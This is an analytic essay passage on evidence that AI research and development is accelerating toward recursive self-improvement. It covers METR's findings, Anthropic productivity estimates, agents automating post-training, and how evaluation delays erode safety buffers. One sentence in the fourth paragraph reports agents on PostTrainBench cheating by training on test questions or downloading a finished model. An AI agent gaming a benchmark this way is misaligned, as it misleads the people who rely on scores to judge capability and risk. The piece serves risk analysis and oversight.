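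There were reasonable doubts before METR's investigation. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, argued that the strong results of Anthropic's Mythos model were a single data point and might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute. He also thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly. METR's later finding that faster compute growth wasn't the cause weakens the compute explanation. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's public models alone could still fit a single jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old rate, but that this explanation no longer works once unreleased models are included. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.)

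Gains in researchers' productivity don't translate directly into faster progress. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model estimated, on average, that AI made them about 12 times as productive, double their estimate from a few months earlier. Progress is only about twice as fast, which suggests that they overestimated the benefit or that something else, such as compute for experiments, holds research back. However, METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks large enough to prevent further acceleration.

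AI also still depends on people for much of this work. Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, summarised METR's conclusions by writing that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself, but that development could accelerate further by default (quoted in ETV Bharat, 2026, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*).

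For released weights, whether AI helps outsiders with post-training matters more. *RSI-Prime* (2026), a paper on training agents for this work, cites a finding that agents can fix code and run training repeatedly but rarely change their original strategy when results are poor. That suggests they can carry out known methods more easily than they can find better ones. Still, progress is quick. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists three recent systems that improved PostTrainBench results by giving agents a more structured way to find data, plan and record experiments. Some agents on that benchmark have cheated by training on the test questions or downloading a finished model, so higher scores don't always mean better post-training.

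If the rate is rising, a developer has to keep updating the buffer, based on how fast it expects models to improve before the next test and not just how fast they improved before the last one. Anthropic has started to do something like this for AI research itself. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that on 10 November the company declared that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on its overall pace and the models it expected to build. A document from the day before had concluded, with some uncertainty, that the company's newest released model didn't meet the threshold. Acting on a forecast like this serves the same purpose as a buffer, because protections can start before a test shows that a model is dangerous.

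Delays in testing and review also use up the buffer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months later. At a combined rate of 35x a year, new models would have gained about 3x in effective compute by then, which is most of a 4x buffer.
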